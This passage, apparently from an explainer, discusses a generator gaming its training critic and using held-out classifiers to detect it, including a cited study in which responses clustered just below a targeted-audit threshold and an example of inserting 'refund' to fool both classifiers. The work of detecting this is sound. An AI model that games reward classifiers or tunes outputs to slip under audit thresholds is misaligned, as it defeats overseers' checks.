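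Retraining the critic gives up the advantages of freezing it. The standard the generator has to meet changes, scores from different rounds are no longer comparable, and each round needs fresh labels. Developers who skip the labeling by assuming that every text has the requested label risk training the critic on the generator's mistakes. Keeping a copy of the original critic allows scores to be compared across rounds, but doesn't solve the other problems.

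### What a held-out classifier can reveal

A held-out classifier helps detect a narrower failure, in which the generator exploits errors peculiar to the training critic. Suppose the training critic assigns the intended label to 80% of generated texts at first, then 90% and finally 97%, while the held-out classifier does so for 79%, 86% and 82%. The generator's early gains were partly real and partly specific to the training critic, and it probably got worse afterwards. Developers who saw only the training critic's figures would have kept the final version.

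The gap widens in practice. Wang and colleagues set targeted audits to trigger when the training critic scored a response much higher than a critic from another family did. They chose a threshold that 5% of the original responses exceeded, and during training the share of responses above it rose to 8.2%.

A constant gap is less worrying, since one classifier may simply be more lenient, like the critics that favoured their own family by a fixed amount. A widening gap is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the generator is gaming the classifier. The two classifiers may define a label differently, or respond differently to a harmless change of format, as happened with the X-ray checklists.

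The held-out classifier loses its value if it influences training. Wang and colleagues looked for responses that fell just short of triggering the targeted audits and found 3.7% more than expected, compared with 0.1% more under random audits, which have no threshold to avoid. The difference could be due to chance. Using the held-out classifier's score to choose among many saved generators creates a problem similar to training on it, because this is also picking the best of n. The final evaluation then needs a third classifier or human raters.

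Even if no gap appears between their scores, the generator may still be gaming both classifiers. A held-out classifier trained on the same human reviews would probably also have learned to associate "refund" with complaints, so both scores would rise as the generator added the word to reviews otherwise full of praise.
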